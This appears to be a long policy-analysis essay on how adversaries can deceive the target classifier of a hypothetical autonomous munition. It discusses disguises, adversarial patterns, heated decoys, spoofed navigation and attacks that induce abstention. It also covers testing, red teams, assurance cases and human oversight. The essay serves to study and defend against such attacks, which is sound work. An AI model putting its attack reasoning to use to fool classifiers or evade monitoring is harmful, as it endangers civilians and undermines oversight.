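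Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that real pictures aren't like this. In four collections, they measured the distance between pictures from different classes as the largest difference at any one pixel. In CIFAR-10, the closest training pictures from two classes differed by 0.21 of the brightness range. Attacks in experiments usually change each pixel by at most 0.03, which is too little to turn a picture from one class into one from another. The researchers proved that when classes are this far apart, a classifier can be both accurate and robust by choosing the nearest class. They therefore blame the trade-off on current training methods, and found that adding dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, improved some results.

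*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) points out that Yang and colleagues' proof that a robust classifier exists doesn't show that software can learn it from examples. The proof also depends on clean pictures and small changes. In a thermal picture taken from far away, an ambulance and an armoured vehicle may each be a blur of a few dozen pixels, and the two classes may well overlap. The proof covers changes only up to half the distance between classes, about 0.11 in CIFAR-10, a limit that fresh paint or a warm engine cover could easily exceed.

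Researchers also disagree about whether more data would close the gap between robust and ordinary models. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* describes a task in which the ideal classifier is both accurate and robust, yet adversarial training on a limited sample still reduces ordinary accuracy. More examples should help in that case. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) argues instead that additional data can widen the gap. Consistent with this, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training sometimes improved ordinary accuracy when there were few training images, and reduced it when there were many.

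Increasing the size of a model seems to help it resist attacks more than increasing the amount of training data. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 vision models. Ten times as much data reduced the success rate of attacks by 3.2 per cent on average, and a model ten times the size reduced it by 13.4 per cent. Some models trained on carefully selected images outperformed others trained on much larger, less selective collections.

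Making models larger also improves their resistance to deception only up to a point. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that correctly classified 74 per cent of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures. The paper predicts that accuracy would level off near 90 per cent as models grew, and that reaching that level would take about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 advanced processors. People in a small study also reached only about 90 per cent. This was because roughly one altered picture in ten no longer matched its original label, so some of the apparent failure is a fault in the test.

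Progress since then has been uneven. The newest model in Bunzel's comparison dates from 2024. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* reports a method that improved on a leading rival by about half a point in ordinary accuracy and 0.3 points in accuracy under attack, on a small network. Hu and colleagues achieved larger gains in certified accuracy, but from a low starting point.

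Tsipras and colleagues proved that this trade-off can occur, but their theorem does not show that it occurs when distinguishing tanks from ambulances. Yang and colleagues may be right that better training will eventually remove most of it for clear pictures. Until then, a developer has to measure the loss of accuracy on the weapon's own images, separately for each kind of error.

### Time, power and range

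Lopez Pellicer and colleagues score 30 defences for autonomous systems on four criteria, including real-time capability and efficient use of resources. Defences vary widely in how much computation they need and when they need it. Adversarial training with a typical ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation per training step as ordinary training, according to Bartoldson and colleagues, but a hardened model of the same size takes no longer to classify a picture in flight. Randomized smoothing adds computation in flight, because it may require thousands of classifications for a single picture. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of this sampling with a direct calculation and makes certification nearly ten times as fast.

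*VAP* (Wan, Gan and colleagues, 2024) reports that a simulated civilian drone took 871 milliseconds from sensing to action. The early stages, which turn sensor data into a map and check for collisions, took 688 of those milliseconds. If the fictional munition had the same delay and flew at 50 metres per second, it would travel about 44 metres before it responded to anything new. A defence that doubled the time for the early stages would add another 34 metres. The aim point would be out of date by the length of the delay unless the software predicted the vehicle's movement, and a late abort might no longer prevent the impact.

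Extra computing also uses energy. Wan and colleagues describe an electric vehicle with a six-kilowatt-hour battery that uses 0.6 kilowatts to drive and 0.175 kilowatts for its autonomous functions, which gives it 7.7 hours of driving. Doubling the power used for computing would reduce this to 6.3 hours. A munition with a larger processor or a second sensor also has to lift the added weight, which shortens its search or reduces its payload.

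Hardening a classifier against deception can also shorten its detection range. Suppose a vehicle appears 20 pixels long to the munition's camera at two kilometres and 40 pixels long at one kilometre. If the original classifier needs 20 pixels and the hardened one needs 40, the munition has to come twice as close before it can decide. It then searches a narrower strip of ground and may miss more targets. At 50 metres per second, it also reaches the vehicle 20 seconds after the decision instead of 40, so an operator has half as long to notice any mistake, including those unrelated to deception, and recall the munition.

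Developers with limited resources for protection may also protect the wrong software. Wan and colleagues studied random hardware faults, such as a bit that radiation flips from 0 to 1. They found that perception software tolerates these faults fairly well, because one wrong number among thousands rarely matters. Planning and control software is more vulnerable. In a self-driving system, between 20 and 80 per cent of the errors they injected into three of its control programs affected the final output. They therefore recommend devoting fewer resources to protecting perception and more to protecting control. This is sound advice for random faults, the only kind they set out to address, but an opponent who parks a decoy beside the road attacks perception and can leave the control software untouched.

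### Abstention

A system abstains when it does not classify or engage because its evidence is doubtful or inconsistent. Abstention protects civilians in many of the cases described so far, whether the doubt comes from smoke, an unfamiliar type of vehicle or conflicting readings from two sensors.

Whether abstention adds anything to a high threshold depends on what the munition does next. In the example with 1,000 vehicles, about 21 fall between the two thresholds: 7.5 targets, 7.4 unaltered others and six altered ones. If the munition leaves them alone, the result is the same as at the higher threshold. It could instead circle and look again from another side. If it then correctly identifies 80 per cent of the doubtful targets and accepts none of the other doubtful vehicles, it finds 46 targets in total, almost as many as at the lower threshold, with only 7.9 wrong acceptances. If the opponent's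 alterations work from every side and the munition accepts half of the doubtful altered vehicles on the second look, wrong acceptances rise to 10.9.

Abstention can also depend on evidence other than the share compared with the threshold. Even if a share of 0.95 exceeds the threshold, the munition might abstain because too little of the vehicle is visible or because its position estimate is unreliable.

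An opponent can exploit this caution. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists increased delay and uncertainty alongside misclassification as failures that an attack can cause in a model. A tank crew only has to make the classifier too uncertain for the munition to attack, which will often be easier than making it classify the tank as a lorry. If crews can do this in 70 per cent of the cases in which the munition would otherwise attack, the number of targets it accepts at the higher threshold falls from 40 to 12.

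Each additional check can make this easier. Suppose the munition makes five independent checks and abstains if any of them fails. If a crew can trigger each one 20 per cent of the time, at least one fails in

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

of encounters. Even without an enemy, five checks that each raise a false alarm 2 per cent of the time would stop nearly a tenth of correct attacks. A check that takes longer when the evidence is doubtful gives the opponent another option, because many doubtful objects could keep the software busy while the tanks drive away.

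Abstention is still a defensible design for such a munition. When it works as intended, the opponent saves a tank but nobody in an ambulance dies, so only the mission is harmed. In the Pentagon's terms, the weapon fails to meet its objectives but causes no unintended engagement. An attack that only makes the weapon uncertain is also usually less harmful than one that causes a false identification.

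The protection can still fail if commanders lose patience with it. If the munition returns from most flights without attacking, they will probably want to lower the threshold or switch off some of the checks. If they do, the opponent's deception will have removed a safeguard for civilians. Developers can reduce this pressure by measuring in advance how often an opponent can make the munition abstain, so that commanders know what to expect before combat.

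A munition that abstains from one vehicle may also continue to the next. In the earlier example, a disguised tank fell below the threshold and the munition attacked a nearby ambulance. A rule that applies to each vehicle separately allows this. A safer rule would treat strong signs of deception as a reason to stop attacking in that area for a while, although a crew with a good disguise could then protect nearby vehicles too. Stopping also requires somewhere for the armed munition to go, because it will eventually run out of fuel and come down, possibly on a village.

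### When holding fire costs lives

Holding fire is not a safe default for a gun that defends a ship against missiles, because if the missile is real, people on the ship may die within seconds.

A simple calculation shows how much the stakes affect the decision. Let p be the probability that an object is a real target, M the harm if a real target gets through, and F the harm from attacking something else. Firing causes less expected harm than holding fire if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means that p must exceed

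F / (F + M)

The table uses invented numbers of deaths.

| Situation | M: deaths if a real target gets through | F: deaths from a wrongful attack | Fire only if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munition searching a road | 1 | 9 | 90% |
| Ship facing a missile or a friendly aircraft with a crew of two | 200 | 2 | 1% |
| Ship facing a missile or an airliner | 200 | 300 | 60% |

The calculation can't settle what a commander may do, because it treats all deaths as interchangeable and the law of war does not. It does show that the correct threshold for a defensive weapon depends on where it is used, so the same gun should fire on slight evidence in one place and only on much stronger evidence in another. The calculation also requires a real probability, and the share a classifier assigns to a class isn't one, especially when someone may be trying to manipulate it.

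Time is the other main difference. A missile flying at 300 metres per second arrives 20 seconds after the radar detects it at six kilometres, so each second of checking uses a twentieth of the time for defence. A munition above a road can usually circle and look again, and the vehicle will often still be there. But if an armoured vehicle is about to fire on a crowded shelter, holding fire may also lead to deaths. Whether the weapon counts as defensive matters less than whether serious harm is imminent and whether anyone else can prevent it.

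The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 faced this trade-off. Waiting would probably have saved the two people on board, but if the object had been a missile, waiting could have killed the Patriot crew.

Firing readily doesn't reliably protect a ship from deception either. An opponent who can't make the gun hold its fire can try to make it waste ammunition. Suppose the ship has enough ammunition to engage 20 objects, and five missiles arrive among 100 decoys that look the same. If it fires at the first 20 objects, it will on average engage about one of the five missiles. Stricter identification would save ammunition, but the ship would let through any missile it couldn't confidently identify.

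Some measures avoid the dilemma without changing the threshold. Keeping friendly and civilian aircraft out of a zone around the ship lowers both the chance that an unknown object there is harmless and the number of people a mistake could kill. The ship may also be able to use non-lethal responses, such as jamming a possible missile's seeker or turning away, while it is still unclear whether the object is a threat.

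Missile defence is also harder to deceive than a munition that attacks vehicles, because a missile has to fly fast towards the ship to do any damage, and radar can measure that directly. An opponent can disguise the missile's shape but can't easily hide its approach without giving up the attack. Motion is still an imperfect test, since the Patriot's software classified the descending Tornado aircraft as a missile. But motion can't distinguish a parked tank from a parked ambulance at all, so the munition has to rely on their appearance, which the opponent can change most easily.

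## Testing and approval against an opponent who adapts

Once the developer has chosen a threshold and a set of defences, three senior Pentagon officials would decide whether a munition like this one is fit for use in the United States military. They need evidence that it will work against an enemy who studies it and changes tactics, but ordinary trials supply only part of that evidence.

### The rules of 2023

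Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires two kinds of checking. Verification and validation establish whether the hardware and software meet their specifications and whether those specifications suit the task. Testing and evaluation put the weapon through realistic trials. Together they must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will function as anticipated "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures".

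A lot depends on the word "practicable", which the directive's glossary doesn't define. Fixing a plywood turret to a lorry is clearly practicable. Designing a pattern using a copy of the munition's classifier may be too, depending on whether the testers expect the enemy to recover an unexploded munition. If they don't, they could pass a weapon that an enemy with that copy would deceive.

Senior officials review the weapon twice. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, together with the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve it before formal development. For the second review, before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the under secretary for research and engineering. This second group must verify that the tests covered possible enemy actions, that a monitoring regime is in place, and that engineers can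 reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, and so are guns that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles under an operator's supervision. A munition sent against four chosen tanks counts as semi-autonomous, so it doesn't need the review, even though it may carry the same classifier as a munition that does. The testing rules apply to both munitions.

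The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. On a plain reading, the waiver doesn't cover the directive's separate testing rules, but it removes the step where senior officials would check that the tests took place.

After a weapon's first operational tests, any further change must be tested to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. If the munition stays the same but the enemy starts using a new disguise, the rule on modified weapons doesn't obviously apply. The Department of Defense relies instead on monitoring, which must identify when changes in the operational environment call for more tests.

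If the developer responds by retraining the classifier on pictures of the new disguise, this can also change how it classifies ambulances, because the classifier uses the same trained values for every category. The developer then has to repeat the trials with ambulances, even though nobody meant to change that behaviour.

### The update ordered in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive. The Pentagon apparently had not published a new edition by early December. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2 December 2026) describes the latest plans for autonomous weapons but doesn't mention a new edition.

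That is weak evidence, because a revision needn't be public. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The 2023 edition is the latest public text, and if a revision exists, its changes are unknown outside the government.

The memorandum calls for yearly reviews of the directive and for AI systems that respect the chain of command. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a fact sheet on the memorandum, adds that any company or other body needs prior approval to disable, degrade or modify an AI system that US forces depend on. This should help keep the fielded model identical to the tested one, but it could also delay a supplier who wants to fix a weakness.

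*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further, arguing that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. Much of the deception described so far works by fooling this software, so there is a good case for testing it separately, especially if several weapons share it.

### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose the munition encounters protected vehicles in 300 trials and never attacks one. If p is the true rate of wrongful attacks and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is

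(1 − p)³⁰⁰

which falls to 5 per cent when p is 0.99 per cent. The developer can therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent. "Confidence" here means that if the true rate were 1 per cent or more, fewer than one such series of trials in 20 would be free of failures. A handy approximation for the limit is 3 divided by the number of trials.

| Rate the developer wants to rule out | Trials needed, with no failure |
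|---|---|
| 1 in 100 or more | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 or more | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 or more | About 3 million |

A single wrongful attack raises the first figure from 299 trials to 473. The last row corresponds to "Improbable" on the Pentagon's risk scale, and no flight-test programme will come close to running that many trials. A simulator can run three million encounters, but the resulting limit applies to the simulated munition, and someone still has to show that the real one behaves the same way.

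Test flights can easily fail to be independent. If the developer flew past each of ten vehicles 30 times, and the munition always makes the same decision about the same vehicle, the 300 flights amount to ten trials. Ten trials without a failure only put the failure rate below about 26 per cent.

The limit also holds only for the mix of vehicles, roads and weather in the trials. The directive makes the under secretary for research oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. It contains no thresholds itself, so an official deciding whether to approve the munition can't look up whether 1 per cent is good enough.

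### An attack chosen after the test

The earlier argument about chosen conditions becomes stronger when the opponent chooses after the trials. A developer picks the conditions before seeing how the munition behaves, whereas an opponent who has recovered a munition can try many alterations in private and take only the best one to the battlefield.

Suppose that one in every 1,000 ways of painting an ambulance makes the munition attack it every time, and the others have no effect. The developer tries 300 paint schemes at random. The chance that none of them is a dangerous one is

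0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 74%

so the trials will probably be clean. The developer then claims that the rate is below 1 per cent, and the claim is true, since the average over all paint schemes is 0.1 per cent. An opponent who tries 1,000 schemes on a computer has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one that works. Every ambulance painted that way is then a target, and the developer has made no statistical mistake.

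If the developer tested 3,000 schemes instead, it would have a 95 per cent chance of finding a dangerous one. But the opponent can also try more schemes, and doesn't have to search at random, because the opponent can optimise a pattern by adjusting it to raise the classifier's score for the wrong answer.

Testing a list of known attacks has the same limitation. If a developer tries 20 attacks 300 times each and every attempt fails, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that all 20 have success rates below about 2 per cent. For a single attack the limit would be about 1 per cent, but it is higher here because 20 claims offer more chances of being wrong. The test sets no limit on the success rate of attacks that are not on the list.

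### What security testing adds

A red team searches for the worst case, using whatever access a capable enemy might have, and reports the most effective attack it finds. A successful attack shows the developer a weakness that thousands of ordinary trials might have missed. If the team finds no attack, the value of that result depends on how thorough the search was, so the report should state how long the team worked, what it knew about the munition, and how many alterations it tried.

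Testers also have to adapt their attacks to the defence. If a munition has a filter that rejects suspicious patterns, trying older patterns on it is a weak test, because an enemy who knows about the filter will design patterns that look ordinary to it and still deceive the classifier. Researchers have often underestimated this step. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated all 13 published defences they re-examined, even though the designers had tried to test them against adapted attacks. Those were digital attacks on classifiers, so the result doesn't predict success rates against a weapon, but it does suggest that designers shouldn't be the only people to test their own defences.

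The findings of two red teams can be compared to estimate roughly how many weaknesses both missed. Suppose team A finds 12 weaknesses and team B finds 10, with six on both lists. B then found half of the weaknesses on A's list. If B also found about half of all the weaknesses, its 10 imply a total of about 20. The teams found 16 between them, so about four remain. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Here the estimate will tend to be too low, because similar teams overlook the same weaknesses.

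Tests of cyber survivability measure whether a system and its users can prevent an attack, limit its effects and recover from it. The Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024) requires tests against live threats, based on the latest intelligence, with trained operators using the system. It distinguishes cooperative tests, such as penetration tests and controlled damage, from adversarial ones. Programmes must also plan how to re-evaluate the system in service as both it and the threats change. Testers repeat cooperative tests for every major acquisition decision, but they repeat adversarial tests only under some of the Pentagon's acquisition procedures. This is a significant gap for a munition, because the enemy may have learned a great deal since the last adversarial test.

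The Joint Staff's *Cyber Survivability Endorsement (CSE) Implementation Guide* (2022) explains why such tests used to come too late. In 2015, the Pentagon's operational testers reported the same serious weaknesses in almost every system they examined. The contracts had required suppliers to comply with security rules but hadn't set a level of performance under attack. By the time the testers arrived, fixing the weaknesses meant expensive redesign. The Joint Staff now wants binding performance requirements from the start and calls compliance necessary but insufficient. A decoy works without breaking into a computer, so the munition's developer would need to write a separate requirement for it.

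*Monitoring in service* is the only kind of testing that involves the real opponent. It works only if someone finds out what the munition hit, because a deceived weapon can record a wrongful attack as one that looks lawful. Suppose a new disguise raises the rate of wrongful attacks to 5 per cent of encounters with protected vehicles. Over 50 such encounters, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is 92 per cent. If investigators recognise only one in ten of these attacks as wrongful, the chance that they identify at least one is 22 per cent.

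Such monitoring isn't guaranteed. KJZZ reports that in the Government Accountability Office's survey of ten Pentagon AI projects, three officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may explain part of the uncertainty.

### GARD and SABER

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has run two programmes on this problem. It started the first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), after observing that researchers were repairing one weakness at a time while attackers moved on to the next. GARD aimed to develop a theory of why trained models can be deceived, build defences that work against broad classes of attack, and establish a common way to test those defences.

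GARD's most visible results are testing tools. They include Armory, a platform for running repeatable tests of attacks against defences, and support for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a public library of attacks and defences. Another is APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patterns in public places. The patterns were meant to make detectors report objects that weren't there, the type of error that endangers an ambulance. Braunegg and colleagues (2020), who assembled the collection, found that the patterns often lost their effect outdoors, but that some still produced the intended false detection, occasionally even in detectors they weren't designed for. They also found that software could flag many of the patterns as unusual.

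This last finding shows the limits of a fixed collection, because an opponent can change their patterns in response to the software that flags them. A high score on APRICOT therefore shows that a defence stops the patterns in its photographs, and a developer needs a live red team to find out whether the defence still works once an opponent adapts.

DARPA's later programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), aims to build such a team. The team is meant to attack AI-enabled military systems, including autonomous ground and air vehicles, under realistic conditions using physical, electronic and cyber methods together. These attacks would test whole systems, which much published research doesn't do. DARPA has published SABER's aims but apparently no success rates, and it would have good reason to withhold any for a weapon in use.

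### An assurance case for the munition

The officials who approve the munition will receive trial results, red-team reports and engineering analyses, and need to know what these together show about its safety. An assurance case is a structured argument that connects such evidence to a claim about safety. It divides the claim into supporting claims and gives the evidence for each, along with the assumptions on which the evidence depends.

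The main claim for the fictional munition might be that *when it searches the approved type of area, it attacks fewer than 1 per cent of the unauthorised vehicles it encounters, even if an enemy is trying to deceive it*. A short case for this claim could look like this.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Security claims on which it depends |
|---|---|---|
| Without an enemy, the rate is below 1 per cent | 300 independent trials in similar terrain and weather, with no wrongful attack | The fielded munition carries the tested model, and nobody has poisoned the training images |
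| A false position doesn't lead to an attack outside the area | Trials with jamming, sudden jumps and slow drifts, in which the munition abstained | The enemy doesn't have the keys to the protected navigation signal |
| No disguise within the enemy's means raises the rate above 1 per cent | Three months' work by a red team with a copy of the classifier, whose best disguise failed in all 300 trials | The enemy has no better methods, and no more time, than the red team |
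| If the enemy finds a new attack, the developer will notice and ground the munition | Exercises in which inspectors traced wrongful attacks within two days | The enemy can't alter the inspectors' records or block the order |

Setting the case out in this way makes its weaknesses easier to find. The claim about disguises is the weakest, because it rests on a search that found nothing and an assumption that is close to a guess. An enemy with a year to prepare would make that assumption false. The table also omits the combination of a small position error and a partial disguise, which might be dangerous together even if each is harmless alone. If two results each have 95 per cent confidence, the confidence that both hold may be only 90 per cent.

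An official should probably reject the main claim. The developer could defend a narrower claim that covers the attacks the red team tried and expires after, say, three months. The claim about grounding the munition makes up for some of what is missing, but only after someone has been hit.

Assurance cases can also fail because their writers set out to show that the system is safe. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. One remedy is to require that each claim state what evidence would disprove it, and to pay someone other than the writers to look for that evidence.

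### A British proposal

Suppliers selling equipment to Britain's Ministry of Defence must make such an argument under Defence Standard 00-056, which requires a safety case for a particular use in a particular environment. The ministry's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), adds rules for AI throughout a system's life. Since 2022, British policy has also ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", so the munition would need to meet that condition before anyone examined its error rates.

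The British armed forces certify that equipment is safe to operate, and separately that its users can operate it safely. A rifle has an inspection certificate, and the soldier has training in when to fire. Spayne and colleagues (2024), in *Operating itself safely*, point out that the two are no longer separate if software inside the weapon decides when to fire. They propose certifying that the weapon is safe to operate itself safely. Maathuis and Cools, in *Risks and Control Measures*, describe the proposal as combining human oversight with adaptive technology, and as covering safety during operations as well as at deployment.

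The proposal is useful because it shows how much the soldier's training has been contributing. A soldier who hears that the enemy has begun to put plywood turrets on lorries can look more carefully at once, but the munition needs new training images, a new model and new trials before its certificate is valid again. A certificate for a weapon that identifies targets without a soldier would therefore need an expiry date, or a list of enemy tactics that invalidate it.

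### Faster fielding or fuller testing

Part of the case for faster approval is that people also die when defences are delayed. In a September 2026 memorandum on drone defences, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of waiting alongside the risk of using a system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Officials are to reuse other organisations' test results and issue interim approvals where tests suggest low or manageable risk. The new targeting doctrine reported by NDTV goes further and suggests that future warfare may be so fast that it requires completely autonomous systems, though it also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight.

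A better argument for speed is that the enemy adapts. If the 300 trials take 30 days and the enemy changes disguises every three weeks, the munition will always have been tested against outdated disguises by the time it arrives. Using it in combat would show the developer the current disguises, and frequent updates could then keep pace with them.

A week after the presidential memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego made the opposing case in a letter to Hegseth. He warned that an enemy might manipulate hastily fielded weapons into hitting friendly forces or civilians so that an ally would restrict US access to its bases or airspace (Gallego, 2026). Such an enemy would gain most from the worst error the weapon can make. He asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this danger and how it was balancing rapid adoption against it.

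Fast updates also make the evidence from earlier trials out of date. Each retrained model is a new one, so a developer who updates every three weeks would need 300 new trials each time to keep the 1 per cent limit. Fielding an early version also gives the enemy something to recover and study. The counter-drone memorandum bars the armed services from repeating a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a "material change creates a new risk", in the words of the department's release, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. If only the enemy has changed, an official in a hurry could easily conclude that no new review is needed. The memorandum doesn't apply to munitions that hunt vehicles, but a similar rule for them would be risky unless it counted new enemy tactics as a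 material change.

Much of the disagreement goes away if developers separate the errors that waste munitions from the errors that kill the wrong people. The Pentagon could quickly field an update that helps the munition recognise empty decoys, provided that the trials with ambulances, lorries and friendly vehicles have been repeated. Some of those trials can be automated and run overnight. Commanders could also use a new version first at sea or in areas without civilians, where a deception would mostly waste ammunition. In a populated area, the burden of proof should lie with whoever wants to shorten the tests, since the people at risk there have no say in the decision.

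Who runs the tests also matters. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that a Senate bill would give a proposed command for robotic and autonomous systems its own authority over operational tests. Its testers would have close contact with the people who use the weapons, which should make the tests more realistic, but they would also work for an organisation whose purpose is to get those weapons into service.

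### Secrecy and outside review

Outsiders can check very little of this. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the department couldn't comment on the review of any particular weapon (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). Some of this secrecy is justified, because a published weakness is much easier to exploit.

But secrecy protects a weakness only until the enemy finds it. An enemy who has recovered a munition may know more about its classifier than the legislators who funded it. From then on, secrecy mainly prevents the public and independent engineers from asking why nobody has fixed the weakness. Officials also have less reason to look hard for faults if no one outside will learn whether they did.

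Without revealing any method of attack, the Pentagon could publish the number of independent trials, the types of protected vehicle in them, how long the red team worked, what access it had, and the date of the last adversarial test. This information would let an outside statistician check whether the evidence could support a claimed rate. Details of successful attacks could go to cleared reviewers who don't report to the weapon's developer.

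As a small step in this direction, Congress has considered requiring the Pentagon to tell the congressional defence committees about any waiver of the directive within 30 days, which would alert them to any weapon that skipped the senior review. According to a summary by ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, the notice would include the reasons, a description of the weapon and the expected duration, and could have a classified annex. Section 1066 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025 already requires the Pentagon to send the committees a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

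## Human control and responsibility when perception is manipulated

Trials and red teams will miss some deceptions. One remedy is to have a person approve each attack, who can stop the munition if its classifier labels an ambulance "armoured vehicle". Whether this works depends on what the person can see, how much time they have, and whether the radio link keeps working. If this safeguard fails and the people in the ambulance die, both the side that launched the munition and the side that manipulated its perception may be responsible.

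### From weak classifiers to human control

Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, argue that the weaknesses of classifiers make human control necessary. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians. It also forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage.
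2. An opponent can make a classifier mistake one thing for another through changes that people barely notice.
3. No available repair removes this weakness, because it is inherent in current learning methods.
4. A person looking at the same altered picture would not make the same mistake.
5. Human control would therefore prevent some unlawful attacks that an opponent could induce an autonomous weapon to make.

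They conclude that a person should remain involved in the decision as a "fail-safe". They want a high level of human control to be required because nobody knows how many weaknesses remain undiscovered.

The second premise is true in general, but its importance for weapons is less certain. Amoroso and colleagues cite an experiment in which a cheap projector, a camera and a computer were enough to make a system read a stop sign as a 30 mph speed limit. Patterns filmed from the air have had much more mixed results. The third premise is slightly too strong, because hardened classifiers resist some attacks, though none resists them all. Neither point defeats the argument, which requires only that attacks occasionally succeed.

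Amoroso and colleagues argue that even if autonomous weapons one day make fewer mistakes than soldiers do, they could still fail disastrously in situations their designers hadn't anticipated. How much this matters depends on how often an opponent creates those situations. Suppose soldiers wrongly attack protected vehicles in 2 per cent of encounters, while a weapon does so in 0.5 per cent of encounters normally and 5 per cent when an opponent deceives it. If deception doesn't affect the soldiers, the weapon has the higher overall error rate only if opponents deceive it in more than a third of encounters.

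That leaves the fourth premise, which is the weakest. It is true of school buses and ostriches, but many deceptions also work on people.

### What an operator would catch

Suppose the munition sends its camera picture to an operator, who must approve the attack.

| Deception | What the operator sees | Would the operator catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| A pattern on an ambulance, in clear daylight video | An ambulance with odd markings | Very probably |
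| An altered heat pattern on an ambulance, in a distant thermal picture | A warm blur labelled "armoured vehicle" | Doubtful |
| A heated inflatable tank | A tank | Probably not |
| A false navigation signal | A real armoured vehicle, apparently inside the authorised area | Only by recognising the place |
| False data inserted into the video | Whatever the opponent inserted | Probably not |

An opponent who knows that an operator is watching will choose deceptions that also fool people. Suppose that 60 of 100 deceptions fool only the software and the operator catches 90 per cent of them, while the other 40 also fool people and the operator catches 10 per cent of those. The operator then stops 58 of the 100. If the opponent uses only the second kind, the operator stops 10 of the 100.

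An operator is much like a second sensor. Looking again at the same blurred image adds little, so the operator is most useful with information that the opponent hasn't falsified, such as a view from another drone, a radio call to troops nearby, or a current map of hospitals.

Out-of-date information can cause the same problem without enemy deception. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) recounts an allegation that a US strike on a school in Iran relied on old data. An algorithm reportedly identified the target, and the people overseeing it missed the error. If the allegation is accurate, a formal human check was not enough to prevent the strike.

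Time also limits human checks. US Central Command claimed that American forces, with help from AI, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury against Iran in early 2026, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*. One person checking 1,000 targets in that time would have had about 86 seconds for each. Many people presumably shared the work, and they may have done some of it before the first strike, so the actual time per target could have been much longer.

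Amoroso and colleagues recognise part of this difficulty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Under such a ban, software could only advise the person who decides, but an opponent can still manipulate that advice. Requiring the software to provide explanations may not help. In one experiment that Amoroso and colleagues cite, researchers slightly altered a picture of a truck. The classifier still labelled it "truck", but its explanation highlighted only the cloudy sky behind the truck. An operator given such an explanation might reject a correct report, and a similar attack could perhaps make a wrong report look well founded.

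The argument therefore supports human control as a safeguard against errors that are obvious to people. For other errors, it supports giving the operator independent information, which is a more demanding requirement than operator approval alone.

### How much damage comes before a correction

Scharre argues that human control can limit the damage a failing weapon does, even if people don't see better than software. He distinguishes three kinds of system. A semi-autonomous system stops after each task and waits for approval. A supervised system continues unless a person intervenes. With a fully autonomous system, nobody can intervene in time. The later someone corrects a failure, the more damage the weapon does, and in the worst case it keeps attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition.

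On this view, an operator is useful even after missing the first deception. Someone who approves an attack on an inflatable tank may see it collapse and look harder at the next one, whereas an autonomous weapon with fixed software will repeat the mistake.

The fictional munition has one warhead, so a mistake can recur only if the unit launches another munition. Suppose the unit launches ten munitions an hour and takes three hours to discover that an enemy's disguise is making them attack ambulances. If a fifth of the munitions hit ambulances, six ambulances are hit before anyone stops the launches. If the unit instead launches five and inspects the results before launching more, the expected number of ambulances hit before the inspection is one, and the maximum is five.

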